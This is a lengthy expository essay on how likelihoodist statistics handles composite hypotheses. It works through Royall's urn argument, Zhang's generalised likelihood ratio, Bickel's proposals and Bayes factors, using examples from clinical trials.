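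So the prior probabilities affect the direction of the evidence as well as its strength, and pure likelihoodists do not use prior probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes their reasoning similarly. A composite hypothesis is a kind of disjunction of simple ones, and its likelihood would have to depend on how strongly the composite hypothesis supports each simple one. Likelihoodists regard that degree of support as too subjective to include in a measure of evidence.

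Sometimes a known chance process supplies the weights. Suppose the upper shelf of a storeroom holds ten urns, one of them a quarter white and nine of them three-quarters white, while every urn on the lower shelf is half white. Someone picks a shelf, takes an urn from it at random and makes five draws without seeing a white ball. The hypothesis that the urn came from the upper shelf gives this result a definite probability of 25.2/1024, and the draws favour the lower shelf by a factor of about 1.3. No likelihoodist would object, because the random choice of urn is part of the hypothesis and makes it simple. Fisher likewise considered the calculation "a perfectly direct argument" when the population under study was itself drawn at random from a larger collection of known composition, but he rejected inventing such a collection when none was known.

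### Where the weights make no difference

Royall allowed two exceptions, which is why the strict view denies a likelihood only to *most* composite hypotheses.

If every member of a composite hypothesis gives the data the same probability, any weighted average equals that probability. Suppose there are only two draws from the urn, a white ball followed by a black one. The probability of this sequence is 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16 if one-quarter of the balls are white, 3/4 × 1/4 = 3/16 if three-quarters are, and 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 if half are. The draws therefore favour one-half over "one-quarter or three-quarters" by a factor of 4/3, whatever the weights.

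The second exception establishes only which hypothesis the evidence favours. Suppose the hypothesis "one-quarter or one-half" is compared with three-quarters after five black draws. The likelihood ratios of one-quarter and one-half to three-quarters are 243 and 32, so the ratio for any weighted average of the two lies between 32 and 243. The draws clearly favour the composite hypothesis, but without weights there is no exact measure of how strongly. Zhang notes that Royall and others who accepted this exception said little about how to measure the strength of the evidence. A strict likelihoodist could report the range, and here even its lower end reaches Royall's benchmark for strong evidence.

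Neither exception applies to the 17-patient trial. The probability of the result varies widely across the rates above 0.2, and at some of them, such as 0.9, it is lower than at 0.2.

### The argument from entailment

One might try to get round the urn problem by assuming that a claim is at least as well supported as any claim it follows from. The five draws favour one-quarter over one-half, and if the proportion is one-quarter, then it is one-quarter or three-quarters. On that assumption, the draws would also favour "one-quarter or three-quarters" over one-half.

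Royall replied that this confuses logical evidence with statistical evidence. If an observation *proves* that the proportion is one-quarter, it also proves everything that follows from that, including "one-quarter or three-quarters". But five black draws don't prove what the proportion is. They are evidence only because some hypotheses made them more probable than others did, and a hypothesis can do worse on that comparison when it is widened to include a proportion that made the draws very improbable.

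The tempting argument certainly fails in the storeroom example. The draws favour the single quarter-white urn on the upper shelf over a half-white urn by a factor of 7.6. If the urn is the quarter-white one, it came from the upper shelf. Yet the draws favour the lower shelf over the upper, because most urns on the upper shelf would hardly ever yield five black balls in a row. Everyone agrees about the probabilities, so the inference must be at fault.

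This is good evidence that support does not in general pass from a hypothesis to its consequences. It does not show that support *never* does so where there are no weights, as with the possible success rates of a new drug. Someone might adopt the inference as a separate rule for those cases, and Zhang, who makes it an axiom, has replies to Royall.

### Too many ways to extend the law

Blume raised a different difficulty in *Likelihood methods for measuring statistical evidence* (2002). One could assign a composite hypothesis the highest likelihood among its members, the lowest, or an average. All of these agree with the law of likelihood for simple hypotheses, because the maximum, minimum and average of a single number are the same. The law therefore gives no reason to prefer one of them.

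The three choices give very different results for the urn. With the maximum, the draws favour "one-quarter or three-quarters" over one-half by a factor of 7.6. With an equally weighted average, they favour it by a factor of 3.8, and with the minimum, they favour one-half by a factor of 32.

This argument for the strict view is weaker than it looks, because the possible extensions are not equally good. The minimum is useless for most purposes. "The rate is above 0.2" includes rates arbitrarily close to 1, which give even a single failure almost no probability. Under the minimum rule, the hypothesis would therefore get a likelihood of zero from any trial in which at least one patient failed to recover, even if 90% of the patients recovered. That leaves the maximum and some average, and Blume's objection still applies there, because the law does not determine which to use.

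In *From Likelihood to Plausibility*, the statistician Monney (2013) looked for a measure of evidence that would cover composite hypotheses and found the same gap. Monney concluded that the probabilities of the data under each parameter value do not contain enough information to define such a measure. Defining one also requires a model of the mechanism that produces the data, and different mechanisms can lead to the same probabilities.

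In Monney's example, someone draws a white ball from an urn containing four balls, some white and some black. In one model the balls are numbered, with the white ones first, and chance selects a number. Any ball that would be white if the urn held one white ball would therefore also be white if it held two. In the other model, chance determines separately what colour would be drawn for each possible number of white balls. Both models have the same likelihood function, because in each the probability of drawing white is 1/4 if there is one white ball, 1/2 if there are two and 3/4 if there are three.

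Monney measures a composite hypothesis by its *plausibility*, which after this draw is the probability that chance would have produced a white ball under at least one of the hypothesis's members. For "one or two white balls", the numbered model gives 1/2, the larger of the two likelihoods. The other model gives 1 − (3/4 × 1/2), or 5/8, because it treats failing to draw white under one member as independent of failing to draw white under the other. Against "three white balls", the ratio is 0.67 in the numbered model and 0.83 in the other. Monney also shows that some models lead to a general rule of taking the maximum likelihood, and others to adding the likelihoods. A strict likelihoodist can accept these calculations as support for Blume's point, because the answer changed while the likelihood function stayed the same.

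### What Royall reports for the trial

Royall did not think that the 17-patient trial was uninformative. He thought that an accurate report of it would compare particular success rates. With 9 successes and 8 failures, the data favour:

- 0.5 over 0.2 by about 89;
- 0.8 over 0.2 by only 4;
- 0.2 over 0.9 by about 22.

The investigators had hoped for a rate of 0.8 or higher. The result is strong evidence for 0.5 over 0.2 but only weak evidence for 0.8 over 0.2, and it favours 0.5 over 0.8 by a factor of about 22. Saying only that the data favour a rate "above 0.2" would conceal this. A reader could easily conclude that the trial supported every rate in that range, when it favours 0.2 over every rate above about 0.84.

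Since there are infinitely many pairs of rates to compare, Royall recommended showing the whole likelihood curve, usually scaled so that its peak is 1. The likelihood ratio for any two rates is the ratio of the curve's heights at those rates. For the trial, the curve peaks at a rate of about 0.53, and its height at 0.2 is 1/91 of the peak.

A shorter alternative is a *support interval*, which contains the values whose likelihood is within a chosen factor of the maximum. For the trial, the interval runs from 0.29 to 0.76 for a factor of 8, and from 0.23 to 0.81 for a factor of 32. The data favour a rate of 0.53 over every rate outside the wider interval by a factor of more than 32. The old treatment's rate of 0.2 is outside both intervals. Bickel traces this method to Fisher, who used factors of 2, 5 and 15 and thought that values outside the widest interval were "obviously open to grave suspicion".

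The data favour every value inside one of these intervals over every value outside it, but not always by the chosen factor, since a value just inside and a value just outside have nearly the same likelihood. The interval summarises comparisons between single values and is not itself a hypothesis with a measured amount of support. Blume read intervals this way in *Likelihood and Composite Hypotheses* (2013), a reply to a proposal for clinical trials. According to Bickel, Blume saw no need to assign a strength of evidence to a composite hypothesis, because the set of well-supported values already shows which distributions the data favour over which others.

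### The regulator's question

Blume wrote in 2002 that once one has the graph, "no further reduction or summarization of the evidence is necessary". Zhang, who worked at the US Food and Drug Administration, disagreed. Many trials are meant to show that a treatment is better than a placebo, or not much worse than the standard treatment. People who run or review such trials need to say whether there is evidence for that claim, and how strong it is. Zhang thought the choice of rates to compare could be rather subjective, and that even after many comparisons it might remain unclear whether the data supported the claim.

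With 9 recoveries, the curve is so lopsided that few people would hesitate, so a less decisive result shows the difficulty better. Suppose 7 of the 17 patients had recovered, just enough for the 5% test to reject the null hypothesis. The data would then favour 0.4 over 0.2 by a factor of 7.2 and 0.6 over 0.2 by a factor of 2.1, but 0.2 over 0.7 by a factor of 2.8. Two reviewers could agree about every point on the curve and still disagree about whether it showed that the rate was above 0.2, because they thought different comparisons mattered.

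Royall's distinction between evidence and action gives part of an answer. Whether to approve a drug is a question about what to do. It depends on side effects, the alternatives and the consequences of a mistake, and no measure of evidence could settle it. A regulator can combine the curve with these factors. But American drug law requires "substantial evidence" that a drug is effective, so regulators must also judge the evidence for a composite claim.

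A strict likelihoodist could ask the regulator to make the claim more precise. If a drug would be worth using only at a success rate of about 0.4, the regulator can use the trial to compare 0.4 with 0.2, and the law of likelihood applies. Choosing 0.4 is a judgement, but the reader can see it and object to it. This works well if there is a natural target, but less well if the regulator only wants to know whether the drug is better than the old one. A rate of 0.25 would also be better, and 9 recoveries favour 0.25 over 0.2 by much less than they favour 0.5 over 0.2.

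The philosopher Deborah Mayo, who defends methods based on error rates, regards the restriction as a serious defect. In her *law of likelihood* posts, she complains that Royall's account cannot handle "even simple one-sided tests", although frequentists have uniformly most powerful tests for them. The 17-patient trial is one of her examples. She says Royall concluded that a genuine test must have a single value as its alternative, when he should have concluded that his own account was lacking. She compares him to someone who finds that a rival method can solve a problem theirs cannot, and then argues that solving it is bad.

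The comparison is unfair because the urn argument gives a reason for the restriction that is unrelated to protecting likelihoodism from a rival. A most powerful test also controls how often people make errors, which is not what Royall wanted to measure. Still, Mayo is right about the restriction's drawback. One-sided questions are among the most common in science, and an account of evidence that cannot answer them directly leaves out much of what scientists ask.

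### Theories and their negations

This limitation extends beyond one-sided tests, because the negation of a simple hypothesis is nearly always composite. The negation of "the coin is fair", for example, includes every chance of heads other than 0.5. On the strict view, data can favour fairness over a 0.6 chance of heads, but they cannot be evidence for fairness against unfairness in general.

The philosopher Elliott Sober accepts this consequence in *Evidence and Evolution* (2008). Astronomers measured how far the Sun bent starlight during the eclipse of 1919, and general relativity and Newton's theory predicted different amounts. A likelihoodist can say that the measurements favoured relativity over Newton's theory. But to say that they favoured relativity over its negation, a likelihoodist would need to know how probable the measurements were if relativity was false, and that depends on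 the probabilities of all the other possible theories of gravity, including those nobody has thought of. Here the restriction seems to be a strength, because it stops a scientist from presenting evidence that favours a theory over one rival as evidence that favours it over all of them.

In the 17-patient trial, by contrast, the alternatives are known. They are the numbers between 0.2 and 1, and each gives the data an exact probability. We lack only a way to combine these probabilities, so the case for saying nothing about the evidence is weaker than it is for unknown theories. Sober does assess some composite hypotheses. For models with adjustable parameters, such as "the relationship is a straight line", he and Malcolm Forster recommend the Akaike information criterion, which takes the log-likelihood of a model's best-fitting member and subtracts a penalty for each parameter. They use it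 to estimate how well a model will predict new data, rather than to judge whether the data favour the model's being true.

Gandenberger objects to likelihoodism on the grounds that likelihood ratios alone do not guide belief or action, an objection that would remain even if every hypothesis were simple. In *Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt* (2014), Mayo recalls that he discussed the law of likelihood only for simple hypotheses at a conference that year. She remarks that this already confines the law to "rather artificial cases".

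### When there is no curve to draw

The recommendation to show the whole curve applies only when there is a curve to show. The 17-patient trial has one that is easy to read, because a single unknown number determines the probability of the data, but most studies have more than one unknown.

One of Zhang's examples is a trial of 164 children with a kidney cancer. Chemotherapy worked for 83 of 88 children and radiation for 69 of 76. The investigators wanted to know whether chemotherapy's response rate was more than 10 percentage points lower than radiation's. The likelihood function depends on both unknown rates, but the question is about the difference between them. The difference has no likelihood function of its own, because each value of the difference is a composite hypothesis. The difference is zero, for example, if both rates are 93% and also if both are 50%, but the data are more than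 10³⁰ times as probable in the first case.

One can still print a contour map of a likelihood function with two parameters, but nobody can draw or inspect the whole function with ten, so the advice to look at it is then of little use. The strict view is also much less informative in such models. Royall's urn argument applies to "the difference is zero" just as it does to "one-quarter or three-quarters", so on a consistent reading the law of likelihood provides no comparison between a difference of zero and a difference of 10 points.

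Royall did not accept that result in practice. In some problems one can remove a nuisance parameter exactly by using a part of the data whose distribution does not depend on it. Where that is impossible, he was willing to use the *profile likelihood*, which assigns to each value of the parameter of interest the highest likelihood it can reach when the other parameters are free to vary. In the cancer trial, the profile likelihood of a zero difference is the likelihood when both rates equal 152/164 (about 93%), the best-fitting common rate. Repeating the calculation for every possible difference gives a curve that one can read like any other likelihood curve.

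Zhang reports that Royall defended the profile likelihood by its good properties, which concern its behaviour over repeated samples. These may well be a sound reason to use it, but the defence is hard to reconcile with the urn argument. The hypothesis of zero difference is composite, its members give the data very different probabilities, and the profile likelihood measures it by its best-fitting member. Royall allowed this when a hypothesis left a nuisance parameter unspecified, but refused it when the hypothesis left the success rate itself unspecified, as "above 0.2" does.

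## The view that a composite hypothesis counts by its best member

Zhang proposed measuring every composite hypothesis by its best-fitting member, as the profile likelihood already does for hypotheses with nuisance parameters. Under this *generalised law of likelihood*, data support hypothesis A over hypothesis B if the highest likelihood within A exceeds the highest within B. The ratio of the two maxima, the *generalised likelihood ratio* (GLR), measures the strength of that support.

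The generalised law uses the same ratio as the GLRT but without a cutoff. In the 17-patient trial, it gives a factor of 91 in favour of a success rate above 0.2, whatever the stopping plan. This answers the investigators' question using only likelihoods. But defenders of the law need to justify judging a composite hypothesis by only its best member.

### Zhang's two axioms

Zhang starts from two assumptions about support:

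1. If even the lowest likelihood within A is higher than the highest within B, the data support A over B.
2. If the data support A over B, they also support anything that A implies over B.

If the highest likelihood within *A* exceeds the highest within *B*, then *A* has at least one member, *a*, with a higher likelihood than every member of *B*. The data then support *a* over *B* by the first axiom. If *a* is true then *A* is true, so the data also support *A* over *B* by the second axiom.

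In the trial, we can take a to be a rate of 0.5. The 9 recoveries are about 89 times as probable at that rate as at a rate of 0.2, and the ratio is even larger for every rate below 0.2. The data therefore support "exactly 0.5" over "0.2 or less", and hence "above 0.2" over "0.2 or less".

The first axiom slightly extends an exception that Royall already allowed. Chalom and Prado (2015), in *Uncertainty analysis and composite hypothesis under the likelihood paradigm*, see no reason to reject this axiom except an unwillingness to consider composite hypotheses at all. The second axiom is the inference Royall rejected in his urn example, so the proof will not persuade anyone who agreed with him about that example.

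The proof also establishes only which hypothesis the data support, not how strongly. Zhang writes that it "seems natural" to measure the strength of the evidence by the GLR, but acknowledges that this does not follow from the axioms. Suppose there are just three simple hypotheses, which give the data probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Both axioms are compatible with saying that the data support "the first or the second" over the third by a factor of 3, which is the GLR. They are also compatible with a factor of 2.5, which comes from averaging the first two probabilities.

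Zhang defends the GLR because it agrees with the original law for simple hypotheses, with Royall's exceptions and with the profile likelihood. An average of the likelihoods also agrees with the first two, so of the three, only agreement with the profile likelihood favours the GLR over an average. Royall defended the profile likelihood only by its behaviour over repeated samples.

### Bickel's best explanation

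Bickel (2008), in *The Strength of Statistical Evidence for Composite Hypotheses with an Application*, independently proposed the same measure about two months before Zhang's preprint appeared. Bickel (2012), in *The Strength of Statistical Evidence for Composite Hypotheses*, derived it from the law of likelihood together with *inference to the best explanation*, the practice of inferring the hypothesis that would best explain the observations. In Bickel's statistical version, the explanation under each composite hypothesis is the parameter value that makes the data most probable, and the GLR compares the two explanations.

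This has some merit. "One of the guests took the necklace" explains the theft as well as "the most suspicious guest took it" does, and adding twenty guests with alibis does not make it a worse explanation. But people usually want more from an explanation than a high probability for the data. The hypothesis that God ordained a particular sequence of coin tosses gives that sequence a probability of 1, and few would call it the best explanation. Likelihoodists can set these other requirements aside as matters of belief, though "best explanation" then means little more than "highest likelihood", and the derivation assumes much of what it was meant to support.

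Bickel later derived the same measure from two requirements. It should equal the factor by which the data would change some Bayesian's odds, and it should never give a hypothesis more support than another hypothesis that it implies. The GLR meets the first requirement if the Bayesian puts all the prior weight within each hypothesis on its best-fitting member. In the trial, those members are 9/17 and 0.2. Nobody could have known to choose that prior beforehand, because it depends on the result. With 7 recoveries, the first value would have been 7/17.

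Bickel concludes that only the GLR meets both requirements, but the three-hypothesis example casts doubt on this. One could use 2.5 for "the first or the second" against the third, its reciprocal for the reverse comparison, and the GLR for everything else. Each figure is then a factor by which some Bayesian's odds could change, provided that the prior may vary between comparisons, as it must for the GLR too. And no hypothesis gets more support against its negation than any hypothesis it implies gets against its own. So the two requirements still seem to leave the strength of the evidence open to choice.

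He, Huang and Liang had already looked for axioms in *Axiomatic development of profile likelihoods as the strength of evidence for composite hypotheses* (2007). Zhang describes their work as limited to finite sets of parameter values and as offering no practical solution.

Another defence is that maxima follow orderly rules of their own. Patriota (2015), in *A measure of evidence based on the likelihood-ratio statistics*, divides a hypothesis's highest likelihood by the highest in the model. This gives a *possibility measure*, on which "A or B" gets the larger of the scores for A and B, not their sum. An experiment with no observations then gives every hypothesis a score of 1, which avoids the trouble with adding likelihoods. Unlike probabilities, the scores for a hypothesis and its negation can add up to more than 1. In the trial, "above 0.5" scores 1 and "0.5 or less" scores 0.97, because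 their best members fit the data almost equally well.

*Is profile likelihood a true likelihood?* (2018) makes a related case for the profile likelihood. It uses an algebra in which taking a maximum replaces addition, so that maximising over a nuisance parameter corresponds to summing over an unwanted variable in probability theory. This shows that likelihoods can sensibly be combined, contrary to what Fisher's remark about Jackson or Johnson suggested, but it does not show that the combined figure measures evidence.

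### What the ratio gives in real trials

Zhang's best argument for the law is that it easily answers questions that arise in clinical trials. In the kidney cancer trial, the investigators wanted to show that chemotherapy was *non-inferior*, meaning that its response rate was no more than 10 percentage points below radiation's.

The best-fitting pair of rates that meets this condition is the observed pair, 94.3% for chemotherapy and 90.8% for radiation. The best-fitting pair that does not meet it is at the 10-point limit, with about 84.9% for chemotherapy and 94.9% for radiation. The ratio of the two likelihoods is 138, so the data strongly support non-inferiority. The support for chemotherapy being better is much weaker. If it is not better, the best-fitting pair has both rates at 92.7%, and the ratio of the observed pair's likelihood to this pair's is only about 1.45 (Zhang prints 1.4).

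In Zhang's third example, 25 patients each took two formulations of a drug to test whether both delivered nearly the same amount to the bloodstream. For the averages on a logarithmic scale, the GLR in favour of a ratio between 0.8 and 1.25 exceeds a million. For the variability between patients, the GLR in favour of the same limits is 1.1, which is almost no evidence. A regulator could use both figures, which would be hard to get by inspecting a likelihood function with five parameters.

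Zhang also used the law to interpret published papers that report only whether a test rejected the null. In the 17-patient trial, a high enough success rate would make rejection almost certain, while the null gives it a probability of at most 0.0377. A reader who knew only that the test rejected the null would therefore calculate a GLR of about 27. Both 7 and 9 recoveries lead to rejection, but the GLR from the full data is only 7.2 for 7 recoveries and 91 for 9. Reporting only the rejection can therefore make a borderline result look much stronger than it was, so Zhang recommends using the original data where possible.

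A later application is to early cancer trials, which look for the highest dose that causes serious side effects in no more than a target share of patients. In *A Likelihood Perspective on Dose-Finding Study Designs in Oncology*, Zhang calculates a GLR after each small group of patients to compare the hypothesis that the side-effect rate at the current dose is within the target with the hypothesis that it is above the target. The investigators raise the dose if the ratio favours the first hypothesis by a chosen factor, lower it if the ratio favours the second by another chosen factor, and otherwise keep it the same.

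If the target is 25% and none of three patients has serious side effects, the GLR is (1/0.75)³, or about 2.4, in favour of the dose being within the target. The calculation can also use results from other doses. If one of six patients had serious side effects at the next lower dose, and we assume that a higher dose is never safer, the ratio falls to about 1.5.

Zhang calculated the ratios that existing designs require, and all were below 2. Large phase III trials, which test whether a treatment works, commonly require 6.82, the ratio at the usual 5% cutoff for one parameter. Two of the existing designs require much more evidence to lower a dose than to raise it. None consistently requires more to raise it, though Zhang thinks patient safety is a good reason to require it. This useful discovery depended on having a common scale. Choosing the required ratios is still a decision about risk,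 and Zhang concedes that the law gives questionable results in some "pathological examples".

### A new reading of support intervals

The generalised law also changes what a support interval means. In the 17-patient trial, the interval for a factor of 8 runs from 0.29 to 0.76. Blume reads it as a summary of comparisons between single rates. Under the generalised law, the data support, by a factor of 8, the hypothesis that the rate lies inside the interval over the hypothesis that it lies outside. Zhang proves that every hypothesis with at least that much support over its negation includes the whole interval.

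One can also find the GLR for "above 0.2" against its negation by widening the interval until it reaches 0.2, which happens at a factor of 91. Choi, Caffo and Rohde had already judged drug equivalence in much this way in 2008, by checking whether support intervals stayed within the permitted limits, and Zhang's theorem justifies their practice. The law does not determine which factor to use. In the lecture notes *Theory of Statistical Inference*, Evans (2026) still poses the choice of cutoff for such regions as a question.

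This connection lets a strict likelihoodist accept the figure of 91 without accepting the generalised law. Under the original law, the data favour a rate of 0.53 over a rate of 0.2 by a factor of 91, and over any rate below 0.2 by a larger factor. These comparisons are between pairs of simple hypotheses, and they do not imply that the data support "above 0.2" as a whole.

Chalom and Prado take roughly this position, comparing the single best-fitting point with the best point in some region, without using Zhang's second axiom. In their example, an animal population starts with 10 juveniles and 15 adults. After one time step, 23 of the 25 have survived, 3 juveniles have matured and 2 young have been born. The best estimate is that the population grows by about 2% per step. But some parameter values at which it does not grow have a likelihood within 5% of the maximum, so the data barely distinguish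 growth from decline. Such a report conveys nearly everything in the GLR and avoids the most disputed assumption. Its disadvantage is that it compares only individual points, so it does not give the regulator a conclusion about a composite hypothesis as a whole.

### Zhang's replies to Royall and Blume

Royall charges that the argument from entailment confuses logical with statistical evidence. Zhang replies that the generalised law never favours a hypothesis merely because it is broader. The GLR favours "one-quarter or three-quarters" over "one-quarter" only if three-quarters has the higher likelihood, which depends on the data. Zhang adds that a theory would be "really troubling" if it allowed data to support one-quarter over "one-quarter or three-quarters".

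The first part of this reply is right, and it shows that the generalised law avoids the confusion Royall had in mind. The second part is less convincing. Five black draws are more probable if a quarter of the balls are white than if a fair coin toss decided whether the proportion was one-quarter or three-quarters, and nobody finds that troubling. It would be illogical to believe the narrower hypothesis more firmly than the broader one, but likelihoodists distinguish support from belief.

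The problem is worse in the storeroom example. Suppose someone knows only that the upper shelf holds some quarter-white and some three-quarters-white urns. After five black draws, the GLR favours the upper shelf over the lower by 7.6. If that person then learns the proportions of the two kinds of urn, and that the urn was picked at random, the likelihood ratio favours the lower shelf by 1.3, as before. Zhang could fairly say that the hypothesis has changed, because it now includes a chance process. Still, the reversal suggests that 7.6 was the best case for the upper shelf and not a neutral measure of the evidence.

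Royall's other argument was that the prior weights of one-quarter and three-quarters determine which hypothesis the evidence supports. Zhang thinks this only shows how subjective the Bayesian approach is, and gives no reason to think that an objective measure is impossible. This is right in that the GLR uses no weights, but Royall was also explaining why the law of likelihood does not apply to hypotheses without weights. The GLR therefore rests on a new principle, and the plausibility of the law of likelihood does not automatically carry over to it.

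Blume had objected that one could use the maximum, the minimum or an average. Zhang answers that many problems lack a unique solution and that it is good to have several to choose from. Zhang then rejects the minimum because it can count heavily against a hypothesis that is bound to be true, and rejects averages because they need outside information, leaving the maximum.

This is a reasonable way to choose among Blume's three options, but there are others. Bickel (2011), in *Measuring support for a hypothesis about a random parameter*, discusses the *normalised maximum likelihood*, which penalises a hypothesis for being flexible enough to fit anything. It is the maximised likelihood of the observed result divided by the sum of the maximised likelihoods of all possible results.

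For a single toss of a coin that may have any chance of heads, the maximised likelihood is 1 for either result, so the normalised value for each is 1/2. A fair coin also gives each result a probability of 1/2, so by this measure one toss provides no evidence against fairness, whereas the GLR is 2. In the 17-patient trial, the penalty of about 5.9 reduces the ratio of "any rate at all" to "exactly 0.2" from 91 to about 16.

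Many people will find these figures more sensible, but a pure likelihoodist cannot accept the method, because the penalty depends on results that did not occur. If the investigators had planned to stop at the eighth failure, the sum would be infinite and the measure would not exist. So Zhang's elimination works better for pure likelihoodists than for people in general.

Zhang's strongest reply to Royall and Blume is that both were willing to use the profile likelihood, which measures "the difference is zero" by its best-fitting member. They therefore need a reason not to measure "the difference is above zero" the same way. The reason cannot be that the law of likelihood doesn't cover composite hypotheses, because that would rule out the profile likelihood too.

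### No support for an exact value

Zhang points out that the generalised law has an awkward consequence for exact hypotheses. Suppose a coin lands heads in 500 of 1,000 tosses. The best-fitting chance of heads is exactly 0.5, yet under the law the data do not support "the coin is fair" over "the coin is not fair". The second hypothesis includes chances of 0.5001, 0.50001 and so on, whose likelihoods get arbitrarily close to the maximum, so the GLR is 1. With any other number of heads, the GLR favours "not fair".

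The same is true in nearly every model with a smooth likelihood function. Data can count against an exact value to any degree but can never support it over its negation. (They can if the parameter has only a few possible values, as with an urn of four balls.) One could defend this result on the grounds that no experiment can distinguish a fair coin from one with a 0.50001 chance of heads. But scientists often want to report evidence that a treatment has no effect, and under this law they never can.

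In a 2012 paper, Bickel recommends replacing the exact value with an interval. For the 1,000 tosses, the GLR is about 152 in favour of a chance of heads between 0.45 and 0.55. Bickel shows that, under mild conditions, comparing the inside of an interval with the outside almost always favours the correct hypothesis given enough data. This is a good solution when somebody can say which differences are too small to matter, as the investigators did in the kidney cancer trial.

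The problem is worse when scientists test many exact hypotheses at once, for example that each of thousands of genes has no effect. The GLR then favours an effect for nearly every gene, at least slightly, and Bickel warns that this can lead to many false positives. As a remedy, Bickel later proposed *model fusion*, which combines a realistic model with a more restricted one.

One of Bickel's examples uses results from eight sites where some students had taken a training programme for the SAT, an American university entrance exam. The realistic model allows the programme to have any effect at each site, and on that model alone the GLR favours a non-zero effect at all eight. The restricted model allows only no effect or an effect of two standard errors at each site. Bickel uses this model to assess how many of the sites have no effect, then combines the result with the realistic model. The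 data then support "no effect" for most of the sites.

That is probably the more sensible conclusion. But the figure of two standard errors did not come from the data. By excluding small effects, the restricted model serves much of the purpose of a prior distribution, and a critic could fairly ask whether the result still measures what the data alone show. Fusion therefore makes the law easier to use but does not give pure likelihoodists a stronger argument for it.

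### Ratios that do not multiply

With simple hypotheses, likelihood ratios from independent data multiply. For a 0.75 chance of heads against a 0.5 chance, a head gives a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and a tail gives 0.5. The ratio for the two tosses together is their product, 0.75.

Multiplying the GLRs from independent sets of data does not always give the GLR for the pooled data. Suppose one person tosses a coin once and gets a head. The best-fitting alternative to a fair coin is one that always lands heads, so the GLR is 1/0.5, or 2, against fairness. Someone else tosses the same coin once and gets a tail. The best-fitting alternative is now a coin that always lands tails, and the GLR is again 2. Multiplying the two gives 4 against fairness. But one head and one tail together are most probable if the chance of heads is 0.5, so the GLR for the pooled tosses is 1. The product differs because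 it uses a different chance of heads for each toss, even though both tosses are of the same coin.

Counting a composite hypothesis by its best member can go badly wrong when the likelihood ratios from separate tosses are multiplied. Suppose a coin lands heads once and tails once, and the hypothesis is that it has either two heads or two tails. Each toss on its own supports that hypothesis over a fair coin by a factor of 2, because the best member is two heads for the first toss and two tails for the second. The product is 4 in the hypothesis's favour, even though the two tosses together prove it false.

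The error can also be large in realistic cases. Suppose that in a second trial of the treatment in Royall's example, with the same underlying success rate, only 2 of 17 patients recover. On its own, this trial favours "0.2 or less" over "above 0.2" by a factor of 1.5. Dividing the first trial's 91 by 1.5 leaves about 61, still strong evidence that the rate is above 0.2. But pooling the patients gives 11 recoveries in 34, for which the GLR is only 4.2. Rates just above 0.2, such as 0.21, fit the second trial fairly well, but that trial counts heavily against rates near 0.53, on which the first trial's 91 depended.

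Chalom and Prado regard this as the greatest problem with the generalised law, but they overstate it when they say that it makes combining evidence from several sources impossible. Researchers who have the full likelihood functions can multiply them, because each likelihood belongs to a single parameter value, and then maximise once at the end. Researchers who have only the published GLRs cannot combine them. An investigator who reports only "91 in favour of a rate above 0.2" leaves out the likelihoods that the next investigator will need, so even someone who accepts the generalised law should publish the likelihood curve, as Royall and Blume recommended.

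## The view that a composite hypothesis counts by its average

Bayesians replace the maximum with an average. They give each member of a composite hypothesis a weight, which is how probable that member would be if the hypothesis were true, and use the weighted average of the members' likelihoods as the likelihood of the whole. The ratio of two such averages is the *Bayes factor*:

Bayes factor = ∫ L(θ) w₁(θ) dθ ÷ ∫ L(θ) w₀(θ) dθ.

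Here L is the likelihood function, and w₁ and w₀ are the weights within the two hypotheses, each adding up to one. When both hypotheses are simple, the Bayes factor is the ordinary likelihood ratio. Royall made this calculation for his urn and concluded that most composite hypotheses have no likelihood, since the weights do not come from the data. Bayesians are willing to supply the weights, and can also object that the GLR relies on a member picked to fit the data, which, as Bickel concedes, tends to overfit for the purpose of prediction.

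Suppose every success rate from 0 to 1 is equally probable before the 17-patient trial. The probability of a rate above 0.2 is then 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1. After 9 recoveries the probability is 0.9991 and the odds are about 1,097 to 1. The odds have risen by a factor of 274, which is the Bayes factor. Someone who began with odds of 1 to 100, but used the same weights within each hypothesis, would also multiply their odds by 274. So the Bayes factor depends on the weights within the two hypotheses but not on how probable the hypotheses were to begin with.

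### Hawthorne's two laws

The philosopher James Hawthorne, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes two versions of the law of likelihood. The *general law* starts from a probability function that gives every statement a probability conditional on every other, including the data conditional on a composite hypothesis. The data support whichever of two incompatible hypotheses gives them the higher probability under this function, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strongly. The function may represent one person's opinions. The law follows from Bayes' theorem, in which the data affect the probabilities of hypotheses only through ratios of likelihoods.

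Likelihoodists accept only the *special law*, which applies only to hypotheses that imply simple statistical models. Because they do not use prior probabilities, they cannot derive it from Bayes' theorem and must adopt it as an axiom.

The general law covers "the rate is above 0.2", but its implications depend on the probability function used. Two people with different functions can both apply the law correctly to the same data and reach opposite conclusions.

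### One trial, several weightings

The 17-patient trial shows how large the differences can be. In each range below, intervals of equal width get equal weight.

| Rates under the first hypothesis | Rates under the second | Bayes factor, first to second |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 1 | 0 to 0.2 | 274 |
| 0.2 to 1 | exactly 0.2 | 33 |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | exactly 0.2 | 5.3 |
| 0.8 to 1 | exactly 0.2 | 0.57 |

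The average likelihood is 0.069 over the rates from 0.2 to 1 and 0.00025 over the rates from 0 to 0.2. The ratio of these averages, 274, is larger than the GLR of 91 because averaging also lowers the likelihood of "0.2 or less", from 0.0021 at a rate of exactly 0.2 to 0.00025. That hypothesis includes rates such as 0.05, at which 9 recoveries in 17 would happen about three times in 100 million trials.

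If the weights fall only on rates from 0.8 to 1, the data instead favour 0.2, by a factor of about 1.8. Someone who was sure that the new treatment would either work very well or be no better than the old one should therefore count the result as evidence against "above 0.2". With no limits on the weights, the Bayes factor can take any positive value. Putting nearly all the weight of "0.2 or less" on rates close to 0 makes it arbitrarily large, and putting nearly all the weight of "above 0.2" on rates close to 1 makes it arbitrarily small.

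### Different answers or different hypotheses

To a pure likelihoodist, averaging over a prior looks like the subjectivity they wanted to avoid. With two simple hypotheses, the likelihood ratio is the factor by which everybody's odds should change. *A Likelihood Perspective on Dose-Finding Study Designs in Oncology* points out that for composite hypotheses this factor generally depends on the prior, which leaves a scientist with no single ratio to report.

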